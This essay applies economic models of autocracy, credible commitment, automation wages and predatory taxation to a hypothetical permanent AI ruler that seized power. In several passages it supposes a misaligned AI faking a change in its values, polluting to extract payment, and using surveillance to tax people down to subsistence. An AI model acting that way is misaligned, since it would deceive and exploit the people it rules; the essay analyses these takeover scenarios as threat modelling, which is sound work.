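Suppose a workshop costs 100 to build and would earn its owner 15 a year after tax. If she wants a return of 10 percent and expects to keep the workshop, it is worth 150 to her, so she builds it. If she thinks the ruler has about a 10 percent chance of seizing it in any year, it is worth only about 75, so she doesn't build it. The ruler then loses the tax it would have collected, even if it never intended to seize the workshop.

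An autocrat therefore has good reason to promise that he will never confiscate anything. But Olson pointed out that no court can enforce this promise, because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge. His subjects also know that his hold on power might weaken and shorten his time horizon. Olson concluded that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible, and that this made his own model of autocracy somewhat too optimistic.

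Democratic leaders often expect to hold office for less time than autocrats do. Yet people in stable democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, and capital flows to those countries from dictatorships that have much less of it. Olson argued that this happens because property there depends on courts that outlast any particular government. People can therefore plan for the distant future under a series of impatient leaders, if none of them can overrule the courts.

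The problem also undermines the idea of bargaining with a ruler before giving it power. *The Uneasy Case for the Flat Tax* (Buckley and Rasmusen, 2000) explains that a would-be ruler has a strong incentive to promise restraint but none to keep the promise once in power. Thomas Hobbes made the same point in 1651, writing that covenants are only words and breath without a sword to enforce them. Choosing among several candidates does not help, because all of them will promise to take as little as possible and the winner will break its word. The same would be true of an irreversible choice among competing AI systems.

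Buckley and Rasmusen suggested that a government might behave better if taxes gave it a larger share of growth. They favoured progressive taxes, which take a higher percentage of higher incomes, because a government that gained more from prosperity would demand a larger bribe before it passed a harmful regulation. This relies on the government's interests rather than its honesty. But an absolute ruler could change the tax schedule at any time, including the part meant to restrain it.

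A patient ruler might not need a court to make its promises believable. It would keep them because looting would cost it too much in later taxes, and people who understood this could safely invest. This is the best answer to Olson, and Thompson's third case implies it. But people would have to know the ruler's discount factor, which depends on dangers and opportunities they may not be able to see.

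Their investment can also make looting more attractive. In the earlier example, a discount factor of 0.75 is just high enough for the ruler to tax. Suppose people feel reassured and build workshops and plant orchards, which raises the available loot from 100 to 150 and the yearly tax from 30 to 40. The ruler now needs a discount factor of at least 0.759 to keep taxing, so it loots. People who foresaw this would stop investing before looting became the ruler's better option.

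### How security weakens a promise

In Myerson's model, a ruler promises to pay the captains he needs to defeat a rival, but once he has won, he is tempted to break that promise. Myerson compared what happens when the captains have different ways of punishing him.

An absolute ruler deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, only that captain deserts him. In a "weak court", the captains meet and learn how he treats the others, and if he cheats one, they all refuse to fight for him when the next challenger arrives. A "strong court" can remove him immediately.

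In Myerson's numerical example, an absolute ruler cannot credibly promise to pay any captains if his rivals have more than about 12. The limit is about 16 for a ruler with a weak court and about 38 for one with a strong court. A leader competing for power therefore does better if his supporters can overthrow him, because they then have more reason to believe he will pay them.

A weak court can punish a ruler only when someone challenges him, so his promises become less credible as challenges become rarer. This counts against the idea that permanence makes a ruler trustworthy. Myerson derived an upper limit on the share of revenue that such a ruler can credibly promise. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the limit is 80 percent if challenges come every five years on average, 17 percent if they come once a century, and zero if they never come.

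Removing the risk of overthrow would make a ruler more patient, but it would also remove the chance for its supporters to punish it. The two effects need not cancel out, because Myerson's captains can hurt the ruler only by refusing to fight, whereas taxpayers can also invest less. Myerson's autocrat still has to keep his promises to his captains, but an AI ruler that did not need human supporters to stay in power would have no such group to keep promises to.

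### Rulers who gave up power

Some rulers have accepted limits on what they could take, and the economist Yoram Barzel explained why this might benefit them in *Property rights and the evolution of the state* (2000). He argued that subjects produce more only if they have secure rights, and that a despot can guarantee those rights by giving up some of his own power. The extra wealth is especially useful to him for defence against outside enemies, so a permanent AI ruler with no rivals would have less need of it.

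Thompson thinks that even a misaligned system might choose to limit itself, for example by committing to a fixed tax schedule, to due process before it took anything, or to a maximum share of output. It would come out ahead if people then produced enough extra. Thompson does not explain what would make the commitment hold, even though the system in this case is too strong for anyone to punish.

England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 is the best-known example of a government whose promises became more credible. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies how the new constitutional arrangements affected the government's behaviour. According to PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, it starts from the idea that a rule has very different effects when the sovereign can easily revise it than when it is fixed. After the revolution, the Crown could no longer change the important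 rules alone. Barzel's *Confiscation by the Ruler* notes that North and Weingast found a drastic fall in the cost of government borrowing. Lenders evidently thought they were more likely to be repaid.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the Revolution. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) describes critics who found no sharp improvement in interest rates on government debt or in the protection of property after 1688, but it defends the Revolution's importance by pointing to other reforms. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that giving several bodies a veto makes a government's promises more credible only under some political conditions. In an economy divided between owners of land and owners of capital, the effect depends on how the parties represent the two groups' interests. Vetoes do not protect lenders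 if everyone who holds one would gain from a default.

England is also a poor example of a ruler choosing to limit its own power. According to Olson, after decades of conflict, no group was strong enough to impose its will on the others, and none wanted to give the new king and queen the power to do so. The winners accepted a Parliament that included them all, and they accepted independent judges as insurance against each other.

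Much the same was true of Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that limited King John's powers. The article *Magna Carta* treats it as a bargain between two groups of barons, one loyal to the king and one in rebellion, both of which could fight. Such an agreement was more likely when barons could move large resources out of the king's reach. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* recounts that the charter failed to constrain the government at first and did so only later. The limits on English monarchs came from people with their own soldiers or money, and a permanent AI ruler's subjects would have no comparable way to force it to bargain.

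### Whether an AI could make its commitments checkable

An AI ruler could publish a complete record of everything it took, in a form that anyone could check, which no king could do. If it broke a promise, everyone would find out at the same time and could stop investing. The weak court in Myerson's example similarly lets captains act together once they know that the ruler has cheated one of them. In that example, the court adds only a little to the ruler's credibility, much less than the power to remove him would.

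A record also shows only what the ruler has done. To show what it will do, the ruler might publish its own program, with the limit on taxes built in. At present this would prove little because, as Thompson notes, designers cannot reliably detect when and why even rudimentary AI systems will pursue particular subgoals. Better inspection methods could change that, but people would also need to know that the program they inspected was the one in charge and that no other copy was running without the limit.

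Even a perfect inspection would not prevent the ruler from replacing the program the next day. North and Weingast thought that a rule the ruler can rewrite would do little for investment. A ruler might sincerely announce a limit and later find that it would benefit from removing that limit.

Research on fisheries shows how this can happen without deceit. *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* considers a planner who is impatient about the near future but patient about the distant future. The planner fishes heavily now and intends to let the stock recover later. When the time comes, the planner may feel the same impatience and put off the recovery again. An AI ruler with the same impatience could keep promising that its heavy taxes were temporary.

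To prevent itself from revising a commitment, the ruler would have to put something out of its own reach. It could give people sole control of power stations that it needed, or deposit something valuable with an institution that would keep it if the ruler broke its word. Either arrangement could work only if the ruler were unable to take back the power stations or the deposit by force, and a ruler limited in this way would no longer have final authority over the territory. Barzel's despot likewise makes his subjects' rights secure by giving up some of his power.

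An AI system might also be able to change what it wants, which a king can do only to a limited extent, and make itself value keeping promises as an end in itself. Such a change might last without a court to enforce it, because a system that cared about keeping its promises would have a reason not to remove that concern. The change would not protect people from a mistake in later training or from a rival that took over. People would also have to verify that the change was real, because a ruler that cared only about revenue would do better to fake it and remain free to loot.

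## Whether an AI ruler would need what people produce

Olson's bandit needed the farmers because nobody else would grow the grain. An AI ruler might be able to make whatever it wanted with machines. Human output would then be worth little to it, so it would have little reason to protect that output, however patient it was.

Thompson replies with *comparative advantage*, a principle David Ricardo made famous in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Two parties can both gain from trade if each specializes in the work that requires it to give up the least other output. Thompson supposes that an AI system is better than people at everything, including making zinc. Its computing power might still be worth more in interstellar engineering or the design of tiny machines, in which case it would do better to leave the zinc to people and tax what they make.

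### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose that in one day a machine can produce either 100 engineering designs or 20 kilos of zinc, and a person can produce either 1 design or 10 kilos of zinc. The machine is 100 times as productive as the person at design but only twice as productive at making zinc.

A ruler that wants 10 kilos of zinc could use the machine for half a day, giving up the 50 designs it would have produced in that time. If the person makes the zinc instead, the ruler gives up only the one design that the person could have produced. The person therefore saves the ruler half a day of machine time, despite being worse than the machine at both tasks.

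But half a day of machine time may not be worth much. If the ruler can build and run another machine for the price of two loaves of bread a day, the person's work is worth one loaf a day. The principle still holds, and the person still has a job, but the job may not pay enough to live on.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this objection in full. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that can replace people in every kind of work. Barnett points out that comparative advantage means both sides gain from trade, but it sets no minimum on what either side earns. When only people can work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting shortage raises the survivors' pay. If machines can do the same work, a shortage of people no longer pushes wages up. Wages can then fall to the cost of running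 a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

### When a person is worth keeping

Suppose a person produces 10 units and needs 4 of them to live. The ruler can take at most 6. The person also uses land and energy that the ruler could use for something else, so the ruler gains from keeping that person only if the land and energy are worth less than 6 in another use. The threshold is lower in practice, because people who lose everything above subsistence have no reason to produce it. With a tax of 50 percent, the ruler would collect 5, so the land and energy would have to be worth less than 5 in another use.

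Cheap machine labour makes the person's output less valuable to the ruler, who can get the same thing from a machine. It can also make the land and energy more valuable, because the ruler could use them to run more machines. But it also makes food and housing cheaper, which works in people's favour. The invented figures below combine all three effects.

| Value to the ruler, per person | Machines are expensive | Machines are cheap, land and energy are scarce | Machines are cheap, land and energy are plentiful |
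|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| What the person needs to live | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Most the ruler can take | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Land and energy in their best other use | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Most the ruler can gain by keeping the person | 5 | −1 | 2 |

In this example, cheap machines make people a burden to the ruler only if the machines also compete with them for something the ruler cannot easily get more of.

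Olson applied much the same test when he judged that hunter-gatherers' captives were not worth guarding. He cited a survey of ethnographic accounts, which hardly ever mentioned slaves in the simplest societies but often mentioned them in more advanced farming ones. People became worth capturing once they could grow much more than they ate. The stationary bandit's interest in his subjects depended on farming technology, and a different technology could remove it.

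Being useless as captives did hunter-gatherers no harm. It would be more dangerous for people whose ruler had another use for their land.

Thompson argues that even an AI system that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them in the long run. In the case shown in the table's middle column, doing so would not increase what it could extract, so the same self-interest would lead the ruler to stop feeding people.

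### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what people's work might be worth if computers could do every kind of valuable work and computing power kept growing. In this model, people still earn wages because computing power is never free. A worker who does a job saves the computing power it would otherwise take, and the wage can be no higher than the value of that computing power.

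Restrepo shows why people would not keep any essential tasks to themselves, although Ricardo's principle might suggest that they would. Energy production, for example, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and a fixed number of people cannot expand it indefinitely, so machines eventually do it too. People may keep some work that growth does not depend on, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. Their pay for that work is also limited, because automating it would become worthwhile if pay rose far enough.

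As computing power grows, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

A tiny share of output would not by itself end the ruler's interest in people. A rancher who strikes oil can keep cattle that bring in a thousandth of his income, provided they bring in more than they cost. The ruler's interest depends on how much people produce above their cost, and Restrepo's model is fairly encouraging about this, since total wages in it are at least as high as before AI.

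The proof uses a thought experiment in which a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI, where they would produce as much per person as people did before AI. If they were adding less than that to the automated economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must be adding at least that much by staying.

This works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with the machines for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof then fails. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. The combined income from wages and land would also still rise, and people own the land. But owning land would not help people much under an AI ruler that could take it from them.

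Barnett expects the scarcity of land and energy to push wages down eventually. Better technology could keep wages up for many years, but it cannot improve for ever. If productivity grew by 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A permanent ruler would still be in power when technology reached its limits. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century.

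The fall might also come suddenly. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek suggests that automation will probably raise wages until it passes some threshold, and that wages will then collapse. If a ruler's interest in its subjects followed the same path, it would be strongest just before it disappeared, so decades of good treatment would be weak evidence of how the ruler would treat them later.

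Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to become much better off, because they also have other income, such as from investments. The essay comes from Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour and so has an interest in the optimistic view. But the view is consistent as long as people keep what they own.

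An AI ruler might not need what people produce. Olson's bandit leaves a farmer his savings because a farmer who expects to lose them will produce less. If people's work is worth nothing to an AI ruler, the ruler loses no future output by taking their investments.

### States that live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies would lose interest in people for much the same reason. Powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. Once AI does the work, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive to invest in people the *intelligence curse*.

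Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than other countries in the long run. According to the economist Paul Krugman, Richard Auty coined the term in 1993, and the idea is still controversial. Drago and Laine emphasize one of several explanations, that a government funded by oil does not need a productive population to tax and so has little reason to build schools. They expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because it will not run out and could also replace the people who work the wells.

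Their own evidence shows that oil money can have very different results. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

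Eibl and Hertog think rulers' fear of losing power explains much of the difference, because autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and put down an uprising with drones. Norway avoided the curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its national oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Neither safeguard would work under a permanent AI ruler, since its subjects could not overthrow it or vote it out.

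Countries whose oil is running out provide better evidence that it matters whether a ruler needs its people. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries from ten years before their peak in production to twenty years after it, and finds that governments became more accountable to their citizens as production declined. The paper compares each country with its own past, so lasting differences between countries are less likely to explain the result. But citizens could put pressure on these governments, so the result may be weak evidence about a ruler that is immune to such pressure.

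Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a broader version of the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states have served people tolerably well partly because people vote and partly because states needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need gave states a reason to educate people and extend their political rights. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

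They also point out that even the worst past regimes relied on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime with machines to do the work could survive that failure. AI systems might also outbid people for land and energy, much as Barnett describes.

It is unclear how likely this is. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a similar breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped short of full automation, states would still need some of their people.

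### Why wealth alone does not make a ruler neglect people

McGuire and Olson's model gives a surprising answer about oil money. Suppose their autocrat also receives an income R from oil. He now keeps

R + TY − G

R does not depend on his tax rate or his spending on public goods, so it does not affect either choice. In the invented economy, he still taxes at 50 percent and spends 6.25 on public goods. If a school costs a dollar and brings in $1.20 in extra taxes, a rich ruler gains as much from building it as a poor one does. Oil money might help by paying for schools that a poor ruler could not afford.

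Under the reciprocal rule, therefore, another source of income alone gives a ruler no reason to neglect people, so the argument for the intelligence curse needs another premise.

The ruler may have better uses for its money. Suppose every dollar it puts into data centres brings back two. It will then spend on public goods only as long as each extra dollar brings back at least two, so in the invented economy it cuts that spending from 6.25 to about 1.6. Output falls from 25 to 12.5, and the ruler's subjects keep 6.25 instead of 12.5.

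This premise is more plausible for AI than for oil. Good drilling sites are limited, so an oil-rich ruler with money left over may eventually build schools. In Restrepo's model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power, so each new data centre adds as much output as the last. As long as the ruler could keep building data centres at the same cost, schools would have to match that return to be worth funding.

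A ruler might also fear capable subjects. Eibl and Hertog note that rulers of oil states may not want the modernizing effects of welfare, since educated people are better able to organize against their rulers. A permanent AI ruler would have less to fear from a protest movement, but it might worry that educated people would build a rival AI system.

Some oil-rich rulers may also neglect their people because they have all the money they want and see no point in working for more. This reason would not apply to Thompson's system, which always seeks more paperclips.

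The simplest premise is that people's work has become less valuable. If machines can grow the same food more cheaply, farmers' work is worth less to a king. A school that used to bring in $1.20 for every dollar spent might then bring in 20 cents, and even a poor ruler would stop building it. Oil states are a poor guide to how large this effect would be, because oil can make a ruler rich without making his farmers any less productive. Rulers of those states could neglect people whose work was still worth taxing.

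### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may keep paying for some work because a person does it. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch discuss the "relational sector" as one thing that may stay scarce. It covers services such as live performance and care, which people value partly because another person provides them.

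Restrepo argues that enough computing power could in principle make up for the lack of a human touch. Few parents would refuse a far better machine doctor for their sick child because it lacked one. But Restrepo leaves open whether replacing people would be practical, and thinks they may keep doing much of the work that relies heavily on social interaction, because it is costly to automate and growth does not depend on it. Drago and Laine accept that most parents will want human teachers, but argue that governments will have no reason to fund the schools.

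Even a flourishing relational sector, where people earn their living by giving one another concerts, lessons and haircuts, might be useless to an AI ruler. The ruler could tax half of what they earn, but the money would only buy more concerts, lessons and haircuts from them. If the ruler wants zinc, it has no reason to protect this economy unless the same people also make something it wants, or it values what people do for its own sake.

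### Paying an indifferent AI to do less damage

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI system that has no use for anything people own. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might still harm them, for example by polluting the air.

Thompson suggests that people could pay the AI ruler to do less damage. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that the victims of a harm can sometimes bargain with whoever causes it. Suppose the AI's smoke costs people 50 and filters would cost it 20. If people pay it between 20 and 50 to install the filters, both sides are better off. Thompson adds that worse damage gives people a stronger incentive to find a way to pay.

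But a stronger incentive does not help people bribe a system that wants nothing they have. The bargain can work only if the system is slightly less self-sufficient than Thompson supposes. For example, people might offer it zinc that would save it more machine time than the filters would take. They would need to produce a surplus worth at least 20 to the system after feeding themselves, and heavy pollution would make that harder by ruining crops and making people ill.

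Thompson acknowledges that the terms must also be easy to define and enforce. People could pay in instalments and stop if the smoke came back. This would give the system a reason to keep the filters running, but only if it could not simply take the zinc. The system might also learn to pollute more so that people would pay it to stop.

People would also have to raise the money. Clean air is a public good, so a large population would be unlikely to pay for it by voluntary agreement and would need a government that could tax them. If the AI system were also their ruler, they could have such a government only with its permission.

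## How better extraction can leave subjects with less

A ruler who needs what people produce may still leave them very little of it. Olson's bandit stops raising taxes because higher taxes would lead his subjects to work less, hide more of their earnings or leave. If an AI ruler could track every payment, watch every border and estimate how much each person could produce, it would prevent much of this and have less reason to keep taxes down.

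### When people cannot avoid the tax

Suppose an economy produces 100 when there is no tax. At a tax rate t, it produces

Y = 100 · (1 − t)^e

The exponent e is the *elasticity*, which measures how strongly output responds to tax. If a tax cuts the share people keep by 10 percent, output falls by 10 percent when e is 1 but by only about 1 percent when e is 0.1. A low elasticity means people have few ways to avoid the tax.

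The ruler collects tY, which is largest when 1 − t equals e·t. The revenue-maximizing rate is therefore

t = 1/(1 + e)

| Elasticity | Revenue-maximizing rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 66.9 | 53.5 | 13.4 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 78.7 | 71.5 | 7.2 |

As people lose ways to escape extraction, output rises by more than half, but the amount they keep falls by more than two-thirds. Their real loss may be larger, because some of the output missing from the first row may be income that they hid from the ruler and still enjoyed.

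Closing the escapes hurts people only because the ruler then raises the tax rate. If the rate stayed at 50 percent while the elasticity fell from 1 to 0.25, output would rise to about 84 and people would keep 42 instead of 25. When the ruler raises the rate to 80 percent, they keep 13.4. More effective tax collection might therefore make people richer under a government that could not change its tax rates, but it would make them poorer under a ruler free to set any rate.

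Crops offer some historical evidence that it matters whether people can hide their output. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argued in *The Origin of the State* (2022) that early states grew up around cereals because cereals are easy to take. Farmers have to harvest wheat at a certain time and store it for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to look for. Cassava can stay in the ground until its owner wants it, and it rots within days of being dug up. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali found that complex hierarchies tended to develop where cereals were much more productive than roots and tubers, and that fertile land alone did not explain them. Armed groups similarly tax bulky minerals more readily than gold, which is easier to hide.

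In *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions* (2017), Mayshar, Moav and Zvika Neeman applied the same idea to what farmers could keep. Egypt's rulers could tell roughly how large the harvest should be from the height of the Nile flood. A farmer who delivered too little could not easily blame the weather, so the state could threaten to remove him. In northern Mesopotamia, where farming depended on local rainfall, outsiders found it much harder to tell bad luck from idleness, and farmers were more likely to own their land. An AI ruler with satellite images, soil sensors and payment records could monitor every trade as easily as Egypt's rulers monitored farming on the Nile.

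### Why a wasteful tax can protect taxpayers

Economists usually judge a tax by how little output it wastes for each dollar it raises. By that test, the best tax is one that people cannot avoid, because it gives them no reason to change what they do. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan rejected this conclusion in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They asked what taxes people would allow when writing a constitution for a government that would always take as much as it could.

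*Taxing Questions*, Reason's review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, compares orthodox tax economists to philosophers advising a prince, and Brennan and Buchanan to advisers of his potential victims. The prince wants a tax that nobody can escape, while his potential victims would rather limit him to taxes that bring in less revenue if he sets them too high.

Suppose a government could tax everything a person was able to earn, including the value of her free time. She would owe the same amount whether or not she worked, so the government could take all but what she needed to live. If it could tax only money income, she could respond to a very high rate by growing vegetables, repairing her own roof or resting. Brennan and Buchanan concluded that people should want some activities to stay untaxed, even though this would distort their choices.

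They were also wary of retroactive taxes. According to an essay published by Liberty Fund, an unexpected tax on income that people have already earned wastes nothing by the orthodox test, because nobody can go back and work less. That test therefore gives no reason to object to something close to confiscation.

An inefficient tax protects subjects, but at a large loss of output. In the example, subjects end up with 11.6 more when the elasticity is 1 rather than 0.25, but output is about 17 lower and the ruler collects 28.5 less. If a ruler with better methods returned more than about 41 percent of its additional revenue to its subjects, they would be better off than before. Whether people should want a ruler to tax efficiently therefore depends on what it does with the money.

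Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, reached a similar conclusion about governments that answer to taxpayers. In their model, taxpayers resist a tax less when it does less damage, so the government grows. An inefficient tax can leave them better off because they resist increases more. Their examples include inflation, which lets a government pay its bills with new money, and taxes on capital.

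Becker and Mulligan also compared many countries between 1973 and 1990, and found that governments with broad taxes and fairly flat rates tended to be larger. This could be because governments with a lot to pay for choose efficient taxes, but they argued against that explanation using evidence from wartime defence spending, oil shocks and grants between governments. Mulligan (2005), in *Political and Economic Perspectives on Taxes' Excess Burdens*, compared the result to the use of a pacifist's formula, E = mc², to make weapons. Many of the economists who designed efficient taxes wanted small government, but may have helped to create the largest governments in the world.

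The political part of this argument does not apply to a permanent AI ruler, which could ignore taxpayers' resistance and would raise taxes because people had fewer ways to avoid them. Brennan and Buchanan's remedy would also be hard to apply, because it relies on a constitution that the government must obey. People might still make it harder for a future ruler to collect taxes by acting before it took power, for example by keeping cash in use or by not collecting everyone's financial records in one place. But a permanent ruler would have plenty of time to build whatever records it lacked.

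### A separate charge for each person

Brennan and Buchanan also wanted everyone to face the same tax rates, because a government that could set a different rate for each person would collect more. Suppose two people follow the output formula above, one with an elasticity of 1 and the other with an elasticity of 0.25. With separate rates of 50 and 80 percent, the ruler collects 78.5 in total. If the ruler must charge both the same rate, the most it can collect is 72.9, at a rate of about 68 percent.

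Under equal treatment, the less responsive person keeps about 24 instead of 13, but the other person keeps about 10 instead of 25. Together they keep less than they did under separate rates, and the ruler also collects less revenue.

Separate tax rates still discourage work. A ruler that knew enough about each person could avoid this by demanding a fixed sum. Suppose a woman can produce 100 a year and needs 5 to go on producing. The ruler demands 95 however much she makes, so the tax gives her no reason to produce less. She produces 100, pays 95 and keeps 5. The tax creates no deadweight loss, but she is worse off than anyone in the table.

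To take as much as possible from a subject, the ruler must know how much she can produce, so uncertainty about this would protect her. Suppose she needs 5 a year to avoid ruin, and the ruler knows only that she can produce between 90 and 110. If it does not want to risk ruining her, it can demand no more than 85. She then keeps 15 if she can in fact produce 100. With better information, the ruler could demand 95, taking another 10 a year from her.

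Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagined a state that uses AI to find the best tax policy by experimenting on its own population. The system would try different taxes, watch how individuals and groups reacted, and adjust. It would learn how to get as much as possible from each of them, and could also shape their attitudes to suit the policy. The state in their example does this to reduce inequality, a goal its citizens agreed on, but they objected that it would still treat people as experimental subjects.

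No country yet has the records for this system, which would need every financial transaction to be digital and linked to a national database. Mökander and Schroeder noted that even Sweden falls short of that. But the remaining obstacles are mostly practical and legal, and a permanent ruler could change the law.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained an AI tax planner in a small simulated economy. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns which ones raise its score. Four AI workers with different levels of skill gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets ten times in each run and shares all the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn how to respond to the taxes while the planner learns how to set them.

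The planner's score was total income multiplied by a measure of equality. Compared with an economy without taxes, the planner raised equality by 47 percent and lowered total income by 11 percent. Its score was 16 percent higher than that of a leading tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When Zheng and colleagues tried one of the planner's tax schedules on people playing a simplified version of the game for money, it scored about the same as Saez's formula.

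These results came from the objective that Zheng and colleagues chose. They pointed out that the same method could pursue any social objective, and that the planner could start with no knowledge of economics. They did not train a planner to keep the coins for itself, but doing so would require only a different score, and that planner would have no reason to give back any revenue.

Saez's formula is equally flexible because it includes a number for how much the planner values extra income for the people who pay a tax. If that number is zero, the best rate becomes 1/(1 + αe), where α describes how incomes are distributed. When α is 1, this is the selfish ruler's rate. A well-meaning government might set that number to zero for its richest taxpayers, because it has better uses for their last dollar than they do, while a selfish ruler would set it to zero for everyone.

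Zheng and colleagues' planner gave every worker the same tax schedule. It could see what workers owned but not how skilled they were, and it would have needed more information to work out a separate charge for each of them. Zheng and colleagues warned that richer data might make individual taxation possible, and that someone could use a future version of the planner to increase inequality and hide this behind an AI system's results.

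### Whether public goods make up for higher taxes

A ruler that takes a larger share of output also has more reason to spend on public goods. Under the reciprocal rule, a ruler that takes 80 percent keeps building roads until the last dollar adds only $1.25 to output, while one that takes 50 percent stops when the last dollar adds $2.

In the invented economy with public goods, people under an autocrat kept 12.5 when the elasticity was 1. If the elasticity falls to 0.25, the autocrat raises the tax rate from 50 to 80 percent but also spends more than four times as much on public goods. Output nearly triples, and people keep about 14.3. If the elasticity falls to 0.1, they keep only 10.2. More effective taxation therefore helps people a little at first and then hurts them, while the ruler's surplus rises from 6.25 to 28.6 and then to 51.2.

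This example favors the ruler because it assumes that everything the ruler pays for makes people more productive. Moselle and Polak (2001), in *A Model of a Predatory State*, pointed out that a ruler will choose public goods that raise revenue, which do not necessarily raise welfare. A road may help farmers reach a market, but it also makes their farms easier to tax. A land register settles ownership disputes and also records what land the ruler can tax or seize.

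In Moselle and Polak's model of early states, rulers extort taxes for their own ends, and such a state can leave people with lower output and welfare than organized banditry or anarchy would. A ruler's ability to provide protection or irrigation can even make people worse off once the ruler adjusts its taxes. Suppose an irrigation canal adds 20 to a village's output but also gathers the villagers' scattered plots into one valley, where they can hide nothing. If the ruler then collects 30 more than before, the canal leaves the villagers 10 worse off.

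This contradicts Olson's view that a stationary bandit is better for people than roving ones. Grossman's *Make us a king* supports Olson under certain conditions. In its model, people choose whether to produce or to prey on others. If predation is effective enough, everyone, including would-be predators, is better off with a king who protects producers, even though the king cares only about the consumption of a ruling elite.

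The two models are compatible, because whether people gain from having a ruler depends both on how bad life would be without one and on how much the ruler can take. Suppose people in the first table could keep 10 without a ruler by hiding what they could from bandits. They would be better off with a ruler when the elasticity was 1 or 0.25, but better off with the bandits when it was 0.1. An AI ruler might suppress crime better than any king, which would favour the ruler in Olson's comparison, but it might also be the first ruler able to take so much that people would be better off with the criminals.

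### Effort that a ruler cannot command

One reasonable reply is that a ruler can see what people produce, but often cannot see what they could have produced if they had tried harder. It must therefore leave them some reward for trying, which gives them a little bargaining power. Thompson makes the related point that even an extremely powerful AI system cannot steal what people have not yet made.

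A ruler that sets fixed charges by estimating workers' ability from their past output gives them a reason to produce less, since a good year will raise their charges for every year after. Similarly, Soviet factory managers who greatly exceeded one year's production target could expect a higher target the next year, so many took care not to. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the most skilled AI workers manipulated the planner by alternating between high and low incomes, which reduced the total tax they paid. The planner still scored better than the alternatives.

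Invention is harder to command than routine work, because nobody knows in advance what an inventor ought to find. Suppose an engineer has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem if she works hard and a 10 percent chance if she only pretends to. She dislikes working hard as much as she would dislike losing 8 units of income. If the ruler cannot tell whether she is trying, it must offer a prize of at least 20 units for a solution to get her to work hard, because hard work raises her chance of winning by only 40 percentage points. With a prize of 20, she expects to win 10 on average, which leaves her 2 better off after subtracting the effort.

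If the ruler could watch her closely enough to tell real work from pretence, it could pay her only 8 for the effort. Her privacy is therefore worth only the extra 2 to her here, even if her solution is worth thousands to the ruler. People have some bargaining power because the ruler can't see everything, and better surveillance would reduce it.

Slave owners faced similar problems. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued that they relied on pain where the work required effort and on rewards where it required care. An overseer can easily see whether someone is digging fast enough, but a frightened or resentful craftsman can ruin expensive materials without anyone being able to prove he meant to. Skilled slaves in ancient Rome could often earn their own money and sometimes buy their freedom, while those in the mines had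 no such prospects.

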